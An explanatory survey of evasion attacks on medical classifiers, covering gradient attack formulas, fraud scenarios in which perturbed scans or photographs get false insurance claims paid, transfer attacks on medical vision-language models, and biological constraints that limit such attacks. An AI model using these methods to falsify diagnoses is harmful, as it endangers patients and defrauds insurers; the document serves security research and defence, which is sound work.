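# Evasion attacks on medical classifiers and the limits set by biology

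## What an evasion attack on a medical classifier is

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model, made to cause a wrong output. In medicine the targets are mostly classifiers, programs that assign an examination result, such as a scan or a blood test, to a category such as "diabetic eye disease" or "no disease". Many are already on the market. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 1,016 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2024, about three quarters of them for radiological imaging. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the security and privacy of healthcare AI, reports that 43.8% of studies dealt with evasion and 41.1% with diagnosis from images.

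### From examination result to decision

A classifier takes numbers as input, so the examination result has to be converted into a list of numbers. A retinal photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives 150,528 numbers. An electrocardiogram (heart tracing) is a series of voltages, and thirty seconds from one lead at 300 samples per second gives 9,000 of them. A laboratory panel may contain only ten values, such as sodium, potassium and creatinine. A gene-expression profile, which records how active each gene is in a tissue sample, can contain many thousands.

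From this list the model computes a score. The simplest model in common use is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of each input times its weight, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a hypothetical model predicts kidney injury from ten laboratory values. If a patient's weighted sum plus the constant is −0.4, P is about 40%, and software with a threshold of 50% raises no alarm.

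A deep neural network, the usual choice for images and heart tracings, stacks many layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps between them. Its output is also a score. For a retinal photograph, this may be the probability of eye disease serious enough for referral, and for a heart tracing, the probability of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A gene-expression classifier for tumours of unknown origin can compute one score per candidate organ and report the highest. The authorised products that Mitra and colleagues list include IDx-DR for retinal images, CardioLogs for heart tracings and the Tissue of Origin Test Kit for malignant tumours.

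In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose the threshold. The choice also matters for attacks, because an attacker needs only a small shift to change the decision for a patient whose score is already close to the threshold.

### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's input without changing the model. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model, and a backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger for the attacker to add to inputs later. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its official terminology. To carry out an evasion attack in a hospital, an attacker needs access to one patient's data before it reaches the software, but no contact with the manufacturer. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *FDA Issues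 Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's draft guidance names "model evasion" separately from data poisoning among the cyber threats to AI-enabled devices.

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

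The medical literature uses several terms from that field. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attack may make. Most of the studies apply it to each number separately, so no pixel or voltage may change by more than ε. How large a change ε allows depends on the scale. On pixels that run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.01 is a hundredth of the range, but for potassium the unit could be millimoles per litre or standard deviations. An adversarial example is an altered input that the model gets wrong although the correct answer has not changed.

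A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Few real attackers would have that, but NIST studies such attacks because they test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker either observes only the model's outputs or builds the attack on a substitute model and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), for instance, used a substitute with the same architecture as the target. Biggio and Roli would call some of these attacks "grey-box", a middle category, and they point out that even a black-box attacker knows a good deal, such as what the classifier is for and what kind of data it takes. According to NIST, recent methods that query the model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

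The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model's answer changes as intended, but studies calculate it differently. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and an attack makes it wrong about 450 of those 900 while the other 100 answers stay wrong. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) count every wrong answer after the attack, including the 100 that were already wrong, which would give 55%. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) count changes in the model's own answer, which would give 45%. Dividing the 450 new errors by the 900 patients the model originally got right gives 50%. The differences between these rates grow as the model's original accuracy falls, and medical models are often much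 less accurate than models tested on the image benchmarks that researchers used to develop these measures.

### The two gradient methods

Most of the attacks in this literature start from the gradient, which gives, for every number in the input, how fast and in which direction the model's error would change if that number rose slightly. According to NIST, two groups independently arrived at gradient-based attacks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the idea to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

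x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, y is the correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters (its weights and constants). L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one value per pixel or measurement. The sign function replaces each of these values with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero. The method therefore moves each pixel or measurement that has a nonzero gradient by the full budget ε, in whichever direction makes the model's error worse.

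Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as follows, with the current input marked explicitly here:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, and α is the size of one step. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and x + S is the set of inputs they produce. Π is projection onto x + S, which replaces any result outside the set with the nearest point in it. With a per-number budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. One step of size ε from the original input is the same as the fast gradient sign method.

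Repeating the step helps because the gradient changes along the way. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both methods against a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy. At ε = 0.15, the single step cut accuracy to 60.20% and 20 projected steps cut it to 32.47%. At ε = 0.02, the results were almost the same, at 97.67% and 97.58%. Mądry and colleagues started the iterative attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from digits and small photographs, so it supports using the method as a standard test on medical data but doesn't guarantee that the conjecture holds there.

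For medicine, S is probably the most important symbol. Studies usually define it as a box, in which every number can change by up to ε independently of the others, but the method doesn't require this. Biggio and Roli describe the general case, in which the attacker can choose only among modifications that the application permits. A medical researcher can likewise restrict S to inputs that obey a constraint set, which is a stated set of biological and logical rules, and then see how many attacks remain.

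### Why many small changes add up

It seems odd at first that a change of one hundredth per pixel could overturn a diagnosis. The arithmetic is easiest to see for a linear score, w·x + b, where the gradient of the score is just the list of weights. An attacker who wants a higher score adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, and nothing cancels:

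largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. With ten laboratory values and the same weights and ε, it shifts by 0.001. For a patient who starts at a score of −0.4, the pixel shift raises the probability from 40% to about 65%, crossing a 50% threshold. The laboratory shift raises it from 40.13% to 40.16%.

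Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of their contributions cancel. If each of the 10,000 pixels moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the deliberate pattern causes. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail under attack. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear model (logistic regression) that told handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25.

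The comparison with the laboratory panel overstates how much easier models with many inputs are to attack, because models with few inputs usually have larger weights. Ten values with weights of 0.01 could hardly separate sick patients from healthy ones. A patient three standard deviations from normal on every test would shift the score by only 0.3. With weights of 0.5, the same budget of 0.01 shifts the score by 0.05 instead of 0.001. For neural networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculated that the largest shift grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs, and not with d, as Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed. This is because standard practice sets the starting weights at a typical size of 1/√d. Going from ten inputs to 10,000 then multiplies the shift by about 32 instead of 1,000. In the experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this dependence persisted after training, though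 stronger penalties on the gradient weakened it.

An attacker may control only part of the input, such as the blood results but not the scan. In the linear example, an attacker who can change only 1,000 of the 10,000 pixels can cause a shift of at most 0.1 instead of 1.0, and needs ten times the budget to get back to 1.0. Godfrey and colleagues found the same trade-off in deep image classifiers when they let attacks alter only randomly chosen inputs. The attacks' success depended on ε multiplied by the share of inputs they could change, and it dropped markedly only when that share fell below about 10%.

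For deep networks, the sum is an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that assumption. An original image and its attacked version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the linear term closely predicted vulnerability in the networks they tested. The sum seems a fair guide to why the number of inputs matters, but determining whether a particular heart-tracing classifier fails at a particular budget requires attacking it.

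### The patient and the record

The correct label for an ordinary photograph is whatever the picture shows. In the typical attack NIST describes, the model assigns the altered image to a new class, while people still recognise the original one. An examination result is evidence about a patient, so the correct diagnosis depends on the patient's condition, which an attack on the record doesn't change. If an intruder alters a retinal photograph on a hospital's server, a patient with healthy retinas still has healthy retinas.

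If the alteration is slight, an ophthalmologist who opens the photograph still sees a healthy eye, and only the model is wrong. If the intruder instead changes a potassium result from 4.1 to 6.8 millimoles per litre, the record shows a dangerous excess, and a competent doctor would make the same mistake as the software. This is a forged finding, and it reveals no particular weakness in the classifier, whose answer fits the data it received. A study that counts only changed outputs will score both cases as successful attacks.

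Gene-expression profiles fit neither description well. Nobody diagnoses a tumour by reading thousands of expression values by eye, so the attack has no human impression to preserve. The altered profile can still be biologically implausible, meaning that no living patient with the same other results could have produced it. The same criterion applies to potassium levels and heart tracings, and a perturbation can fail it even when every value has changed only slightly.

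A record can also misrepresent a patient without an attack, for example when an electrode slips or a blood sample stands too long before analysis. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of FDA adverse event reports on machine-learning devices in which over 80% of the events involved problems with data acquisition. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not change its answer if every change to its input is smaller than the sensor can resolve, whatever caused the changes.

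Researchers hold three views of what these attacks mean for medicine. Finlayson and colleagues consider them a serious security threat because medical classifiers are easy to attack and healthcare fraud is profitable. Others argue that biology and clinical practice rule out most published attacks, because the altered results could not have come from a real patient or would be caught by the people who handle them. A third view is that the attacks matter less as a threat than as a sign that differences no larger than ordinary measurement error can change a classifier's answer.

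## The view that medical classifiers are easy and profitable targets

The argument that these attacks are a serious threat comes mainly from one group of researchers at Harvard and MIT. Finlayson and colleagues made it in their 2018 preprint, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) presented it to a policy audience in the *Science* article *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*.

### Money follows diagnoses

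In the US, how much an insurer pays for a patient's care depends heavily on the diagnosis. Doctors and hospitals record diagnoses and treatments as codes, which the insurer uses to approve or deny payment. Some providers "upcode", or bill for more expensive services than they performed. The 2018 preprint cites an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. More recently, according to Chang and colleagues, the US Department of Justice charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

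Insurers respond by asking for proof, such as a particular test result or an image. Finlayson and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that insurers would eventually want an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could alter the algorithm's input could then alter the payment. Their main example starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer ran every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for the mole's removal, a dishonest dermatologist could add a perturbation to each photograph so that the classifier always reported cancer.

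Insurers could also profit from attacks. If an insurer had to cover eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could perturb the mildly positive photographs and pay for fewer operations. A drug company could likewise perturb the scans in a clinical trial if a classifier measured the tumours. The preprint cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion for individual cancer drugs four years after approval.

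All of these examples are hypothetical, and the *Science* article acknowledges that nobody had yet found an attack of this kind in health care. Its evidence for the motive comes from billing. The Endocrine Society's website, for instance, recommended that doctors not bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination, and suggested billing for the component diseases, such as hypertension, instead. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get the claim paid. This is good evidence that people shape inputs when money depends on the output, but much weaker evidence that they would compute perturbations, since choosing codes is easier and needs no machine learning.

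### What makes medicine a soft target

Specialists often disagree about the same image, and Finlayson and colleagues thought attackers could exploit this. If a dermatologist perturbs only photographs of ambiguous moles, a second dermatologist who reviews them can't say with confidence that the label "malignant" is wrong. A classifier is also likely to be most useful in borderline cases.

Standardised imaging also helps the attacker. Clinics take retinal photographs and X-rays with fixed positioning and exposure, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle and lighting, as one aimed at a self-driving car would. Most of the successful medical classifiers of the time used one of a few network designs. Their developers took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on medical images. An attacker could build a substitute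 model the same way and count on perturbations that fooled it to fool the target too.

Hospitals would also be slow to fix a known weakness. As recently as 2013, most US hospitals recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978, although its successor had existed since 1990. The preprint cites conversion costs of up to $20 million for a major health centre.

A fraudster who wants a picture of a melanoma could submit one from another patient, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could therefore catch a substituted picture by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, or by searching past claims for images of the same person under another name. A small perturbation to the patient's own image leaves the blood vessels, ribs or skin markings where they were, so the altered image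 passes both checks. In their *Science* article, they present this as an escalation in which fraudsters turn to perturbations once insurers have learned to catch swapped images. The argument therefore depends on insurers blocking the easier methods first.

### The 2018 experiments

To test whether such attacks would work, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. The first detected diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, using retinal photographs from a public Kaggle competition. The second distinguished chest X-rays showing pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from those with no finding, and the third distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet.

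They ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps with ε = 0.02. For the black-box version, they computed the perturbations on a separately trained ResNet-50 and transferred them. They also tested adversarial patches, visible patterns pasted over part of the image. They optimised each patch over the whole training set, at varying positions and angles, to make it a universal perturbation that works on any patient's image. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the model had classified most confidently.

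| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The figures show accuracy on all test images, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Under the white-box perturbation, the models were wrong every time, with an average confidence of 100%. The black-box results vary more, even though the substitute shared the target's architecture.

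In the same month, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) reported smaller effects in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*. They attacked three skin-lesion classifiers with perturbations built on independently trained models. Averaged over three attack methods, accuracy fell from 71% to 64% in one network, from 81% to 63% in another and from 80% to 56% in the smallest, MobileNet. The fast gradient sign method alone cut MobileNet's accuracy to as little as 21%, while the other two methods, which change the image less, did far less damage. The attacks did more damage to networks that outline structures in brain scans. In one of them, the overlap with the correct outlines fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

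Paschali and colleagues wanted a harder test than ordinary accuracy and were not looking for fraud. They found that two networks with nearly equal scores on clean images could perform quite differently under attack.

### Are medical images easier to attack than ordinary ones?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that medical classifiers are easy targets. They used the same three kinds of image and the same network design as Finlayson and colleagues, and looked for the smallest perturbation limit at which white-box attacks nearly always worked. A limit of 1/255 was enough. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour, so this limit allows a change of at most one level. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin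 images. Even the single-step method reduced accuracy to 1.2%, 1.9% and 30%, respectively. The result seems to extend to other types of scan. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites work in which a perturbation of 0.004, almost exactly 1/255, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

Ma and colleagues say that attacks on everyday photographs need a budget of more than 8/255, which would make medical images at least eight times easier to attack. This probably overstates the difference, because the figure comes from earlier work on targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one chosen wrong answer among many classes. With only two classes, "disease" and "no disease", any error gives the attacker the answer they want. Ma and colleagues' own tests suggest that untargeted attacks get easier as classes are added. At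 a budget of 0.3/255, the single-step method reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to 16% with two classes and 3% with four. An untargeted attack on everyday photographs might therefore also need much less than 8/255.

One of their two explanations for the vulnerability is biological texture. They mapped which pixels most affected the model's error, and in some medical images the sensitive area was much larger than in everyday photographs, extending well beyond anything relevant to the diagnosis. They consider this only a partial explanation because some everyday photographs also have complex textures.

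Ma and colleagues think the more important explanation is that the networks are larger than the task requires. ResNet-50 can distinguish a thousand kinds of object, but the patterns it learned from medical images looked simple. The researchers then altered individual images step by step in two adversarial directions and plotted the loss. The loss surface was fairly flat around everyday photographs but rose very steeply around medical images, so that a tiny step caused a large error. They attribute this steepness to the networks' excess capacity.

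The measurements are stronger evidence that the surface is steep than of why it is steep. All of the medical models were versions of ResNet-50, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of network size from the effect of the images. Paschali and colleagues also found some evidence that larger networks are less vulnerable, at least to black-box attacks. The compact MobileNet lost the most accuracy, and they suggested that greater depth might help.

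A newer explanation puts more weight on the data. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested whether medical images contain patterns that predict the diagnosis but that people can't see and small perturbations can reverse. They took correctly classified images, perturbed each one until a model assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and labelled it with that class. To a specialist, these would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. A new model trained only on them still reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real diagnostic information. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the effect may be larger or smaller at clinical resolution. But if the explanation is right,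 using a smaller network wouldn't remove the problem, because training purely for accuracy favours these patterns in any model.

Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks were easy to detect, which weakens the case for a threat. They trained simple detectors on the network's internal values and measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image above a random clean one (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). The detector that used these values directly scored above 98% against every attack on all three kinds of image, whereas comparable detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs. A detector trained on one attack method also recognised the others.

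Ma and colleagues trace this to where the perturbation acts. In an everyday photograph of a cat, an attack might move the model's focus from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In a medical image, it moved the focus from the lesion to tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the model's internal values then looked nothing like those for a normal image. These attacks weren't designed to avoid a detector, and Ma and colleagues expected that attacks concentrated on the diseased region would be harder to detect.

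### Current models

Newer networks have the same weakness as those of 2018. Chang and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and captions. They imagined a dishonest software provider with full access to the model who helps doctors bill for healthy patients as if they were ill. On 100 images that the model had classified correctly, a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 5%, or to 32% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. However, most of the classes were types of image, such as "brain MRI" and "chest X-ray", and while confusing these is a clear failure of the model, it wouldn't get a false claim paid.

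Later work did change diagnoses. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) returned to chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*. Attacking the classifiers directly reduced their AUC to 0.00 at every budget, meaning they ranked every sick patient below every healthy one. The researchers then turned to image tokenizers, many of them public, which convert a picture into a sequence of codes for a larger model to read. Using only the weights of one tokenizer, MedITok, they computed perturbations against LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-Med then reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina and described a malignant skin lesion as benign. Only 1% of its answers remained correct, while random noise with the same budget was harmless.

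That test used a small set of images and a budget of 8/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, or four brightness levels, but the attacker never used the language model's weights or even the question. This strengthens the 2018 argument about shared designs, because an attacker who knows that a product contains a public component no longer has to guess the rest. Medical training gave no protection. At a quarter of that budget, the AUC of a simple classifier that used MedITok's output fell from 0.919 to 0.239. With UniTok, a tokenizer of the same design trained on general images, it fell from 0.907 to 0.721.

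In pathology, one perturbation can affect many models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed a single noise pattern on one foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to specific tasks. When they added the pattern to tissue images from a collection they hadn't used to compute it, the accuracy of the models they tested fell by 16 to 52 percentage points. The pattern spreads errors over all the wrong classes, so it would be more useful to a saboteur than to a fraudster, who needs a specific diagnosis.

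In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models whose weights are secret, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They computed the perturbations on four public models and confined them to the background, away from the organ or lesion. A language model graded how far the answers shifted to a wrong but believable diagnosis. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack scored 0.74 against the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 0.48 against Gemini, and with a limit of 4/255 it scored 0.33 against Gemini. These grades are not success rates and can't be compared with the accuracy figures from 2018, but they suggest that attacks on closed models are harder and need larger changes.

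Some models keep most of their accuracy under attack. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of MedGemma-4B, a medical image-text model, from 69% to 54%, whereas models given ordinary further training on the task dropped to about 25%. Few systems of this newer type have reached clinics. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, reports that only one product built on a foundation model had FDA clearance as of 2025.

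### Full access and no biological rule

One objection is that these experiments make the attacker's job too easy. The attacker can change pixel values directly in the image file and, in the white-box tests, also has the model's weights. The researchers limit the size of the small perturbations, but they don't otherwise require the altered image to be one that could come from a living patient.

Finlayson and colleagues answer the question of access well in the case of fraud. They accept that a small perturbation requires digital access to the image, but the dermatologist in their example takes and submits the photograph, so no break-in is necessary. Getting the model's weights is harder, so their argument there depends on attacks transferring from one model to another. Transfer worked unevenly in 2018 and works better when the target contains public components. They also suggested that an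 ophthalmologist could fix an adversarial patch to the camera lens, so that every eye appeared diseased without any change to a file. But their experiments tested only digital patches, and anyone who opened such a photograph would see the patch.

The missing biological rule matters less for photographs than it may seem. If every pixel of a mole changes by one brightness level, the picture still shows the same mole, and no fact about skin rules the picture out. The *Science* article gives an example without artificial noise, in which rotating an image to a particular angle changes a classifier's answer. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, so the rotated image could be a genuine photograph. The evidence cited for this effect concerns image networks in general. The 2018 skin classifier was trained on rotated images, which should make it less sensitive to rotation.

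This answer doesn't easily apply to other kinds of data. Unlike a small change to one pixel, a small change to one laboratory value can make that value inconsistent with the rest of the panel. Finlayson and colleagues extend their argument to billing codes and medical text, but they ran experiments only on images.

Human review is a bigger problem for their view. Ma and colleagues concede that imperceptible perturbations have "very limited impact" on a diagnosis when medical experts are involved, because the expert still sees the true picture. The fraud examples therefore depend on the assumption that the insurer's software handles the claim alone, or that the case is too ambiguous for an expert to overrule the software. In April 2018, the month of the preprint, the FDA announced its first approval of an image-reading program that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input. The threat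 is most credible for such systems when the person submitting the image also profits from the result.

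## The view that biology rules out most published attacks

The attacks on scans and photographs relied on being able to change each number independently of the others. Critics of such experiments point out that a patient's results don't vary independently. Because one body produces them all, a change in one usually comes with changes in others, and many combinations never occur in a living person.

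The argument is strongest for laboratory values and vital signs. Real patients produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations of values in a ten-value blood panel. An ordinary gradient attack is not restricted to those combinations, so its output will nearly always fall outside them. The altered record may fool the classifier and still be useless to the attacker, because a simple consistency check could reject it without any information about the attack. If so, a success rate that includes biologically impossible records is a poor measure of the danger to patients.

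### Seven kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Medical example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range | HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is a percentage | HbA1c becomes negative |
| Fixed attribute | Age on the day of the test | A patient of 70 becomes 40 |
| Derived value | Laboratories compute kidney function from creatinine, age and sex | Creatinine doubles but kidney function stays the same |
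| Physical law | Blood pH depends on bicarbonate and carbon dioxide | pH falls while the other two stay the same |
| Correlation | Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells) rise and fall together | One rises and the other falls |
| Continuity over time | An adult's weight changes slowly | 80, 60 and 80 kilograms on successive days |
| Logical rule | Only a patient with a prostate can have a prostate tumour | A woman's record lists a prostate tumour |

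Continuity matters most for repeated tests and for signals. Early attacks on heart tracings, for example, left square-wave artefacts that violate continuity, because the voltage of a real heartbeat doesn't jump between flat steps.

A biological constraint doesn't always weaken an attack. Under the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, raising a 60-year-old man's creatinine from 1.0 to 1.5 milligrams per decilitre lowers his estimated filtration rate, the usual measure of kidney function, from about 86 to about 53. An attacker who changes the creatinine value must therefore change the filtration rate to match. But if the model treats both a high creatinine and a low filtration rate as signs of danger, the attacker would want to change both anyway, so the constraint barely weakens the attack.

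Correct rules are also hard to write, even when they only set the range of possible values. Estiri, Klann and Murphy (2019), in *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values*, set plausibility limits for 50 laboratory tests and compared them with records from two Boston hospitals. Nine tests had no results outside the limits, and the other 41 had an average of about 0.06% outside. But for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, more than 39,000 results fell outside the limits of 0 to 20. Estiri and colleagues suspect a systematic problem in the data, but an upper limit that is too low for patients with large heart attacks would have the same effect.

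Overly strict rules exclude real patients. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) uses 247 rules to keep altered survey answers believable. One allows pregnancy only in women aged 15 to 50, which seems reasonable. Another caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, although many younger people have higher readings. A third requires a diabetic's glucose to be well above average, which excludes people whose treatment is working. Studies that discard every attack breaking such rules will underestimate what an attacker can do.

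Impossible records are hard to separate from rare ones. Röchner and Rothlauf (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, give the example of a breast tumour in a man, which is improbable but which a cancer registry must accept. In the same study, specialists reviewed 300 randomly chosen records from a German cancer registry and judged 8% to be medically implausible, for reasons that may include coding errors and incomplete information. A hospital that rejected every implausible record would therefore reject some real patients' data.

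### The constrained problem

The constraint set C contains every record that satisfies all the stated rules. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every measurement i, and x + δ ∈ C

Here δ is the perturbation, and L, θ, x and y mean the same as in the gradient methods. Each measurement has its own limit εᵢ because the measurements have different scales. Liu uses the same structure but sets a single limit for the whole record.

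*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) defines C by a list of inequalities, gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ, where each gⱼ is a formula that combines measurements and bⱼ is its upper limit. A minimum can be written in this form by reversing the signs, and an equation by using two inequalities. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) also allows "and", "or" and comparisons with the original record, which covers logical rules and fixed attributes. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule. The penalty is max(0, a − b) for the rule a ≤ b, and |a − b| for a = b. An attack can then subtract the penalties from the loss and look for a record that fools the model and obeys the rules.

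Adding the constraint C can only remove options, so the best constrained attack is never better than the best unconstrained one. How much worse it is depends on which changes the attacker can still make. An equation linking three measurements still leaves two of them free to vary, and the attacker needs only one allowed change that crosses the threshold.

### A worked example with blood gases

A blood-gas test reports three values that obey the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation:

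pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( HCO₃ / (0.03 × PaCO₂) )

HCO₃ is bicarbonate in millimoles per litre, and PaCO₂ is the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood, in millimetres of mercury. More carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic and lowers the pH, while more bicarbonate raises it. A patient with a PaCO₂ of 40 and an HCO₃ of 24 has a pH of 7.40, which is normal.

Suppose a model predicts whether this patient is about to deteriorate, using the following score. The weights are invented for the example:

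z = −0.75 + 0.05(PaCO₂ − 40) − 0.10(HCO₃ − 24) − 8(pH − 7.40)

A positive score means high risk. The patient's score starts at −0.75, and the attacker wants a false alarm. The attacker may change PaCO₂ by up to 5, HCO₃ by up to 2 and pH by up to 0.05.

| Record | PaCO₂ | HCO₃ | pH recorded | pH from the equation | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 24 | 7.40 | 7.40 | −0.75 |
| Free attack | 45 | 22 | 7.35 | 7.31 | +0.10 |
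| Best consistent attack | 41.2 | 22 | 7.35 | 7.35 | −0.09 |
| Best consistent attack, pH limit ±0.07 | 43.2 | 22 | 7.33 | 7.33 | +0.17 |

The free attack moves every value to its limit and crosses the threshold, but the resulting values can't occur together. Blood with that much carbon dioxide and that little bicarbonate would have a pH of 7.31, not the 7.35 in the record. A consistent attack has to stop at a PaCO₂ of 41.2, because any more carbon dioxide would push the pH past its limit. The score then reaches only −0.09, and the model still predicts low risk.

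A consistent attack succeeds if the attacker may change pH by 0.07. With the other two limits unchanged, a free attack needs a pH limit of about ±0.038 to cross the threshold, and a consistent attack needs about ±0.057, which is 50% larger. In this example, biology makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

The result also depends on how strictly someone applies the equation. A check has to tolerate small mismatches, because measurements are rounded and the bicarbonate may come from a separate test. If it tolerates a pH mismatch of 0.02, the attacker can stay within the original limits and record 43.1, 22 and 7.35, which brings the score just above zero.

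The successful consistent record has a pH of 7.33, slightly below the usual lower limit of 7.35, so it describes a patient with mildly acidic blood. A doctor who saw these numbers might also be more worried. An attack that follows biology more closely may therefore look more like a forged finding.

The equation always holds in the patient's blood, but a database can store any three numbers unless someone has programmed a check. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) similarly distinguishes the list of values a model receives from the real object behind it, which in medicine might be a blood sample. Diluting a sample with saline to lower the potassium also lowers the calcium and haemoglobin, whether or not that helps the attack, while editing the stored result can change the potassium alone. Biology therefore limits an attacker who tampers with the sample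 much more than one who tampers with the file.

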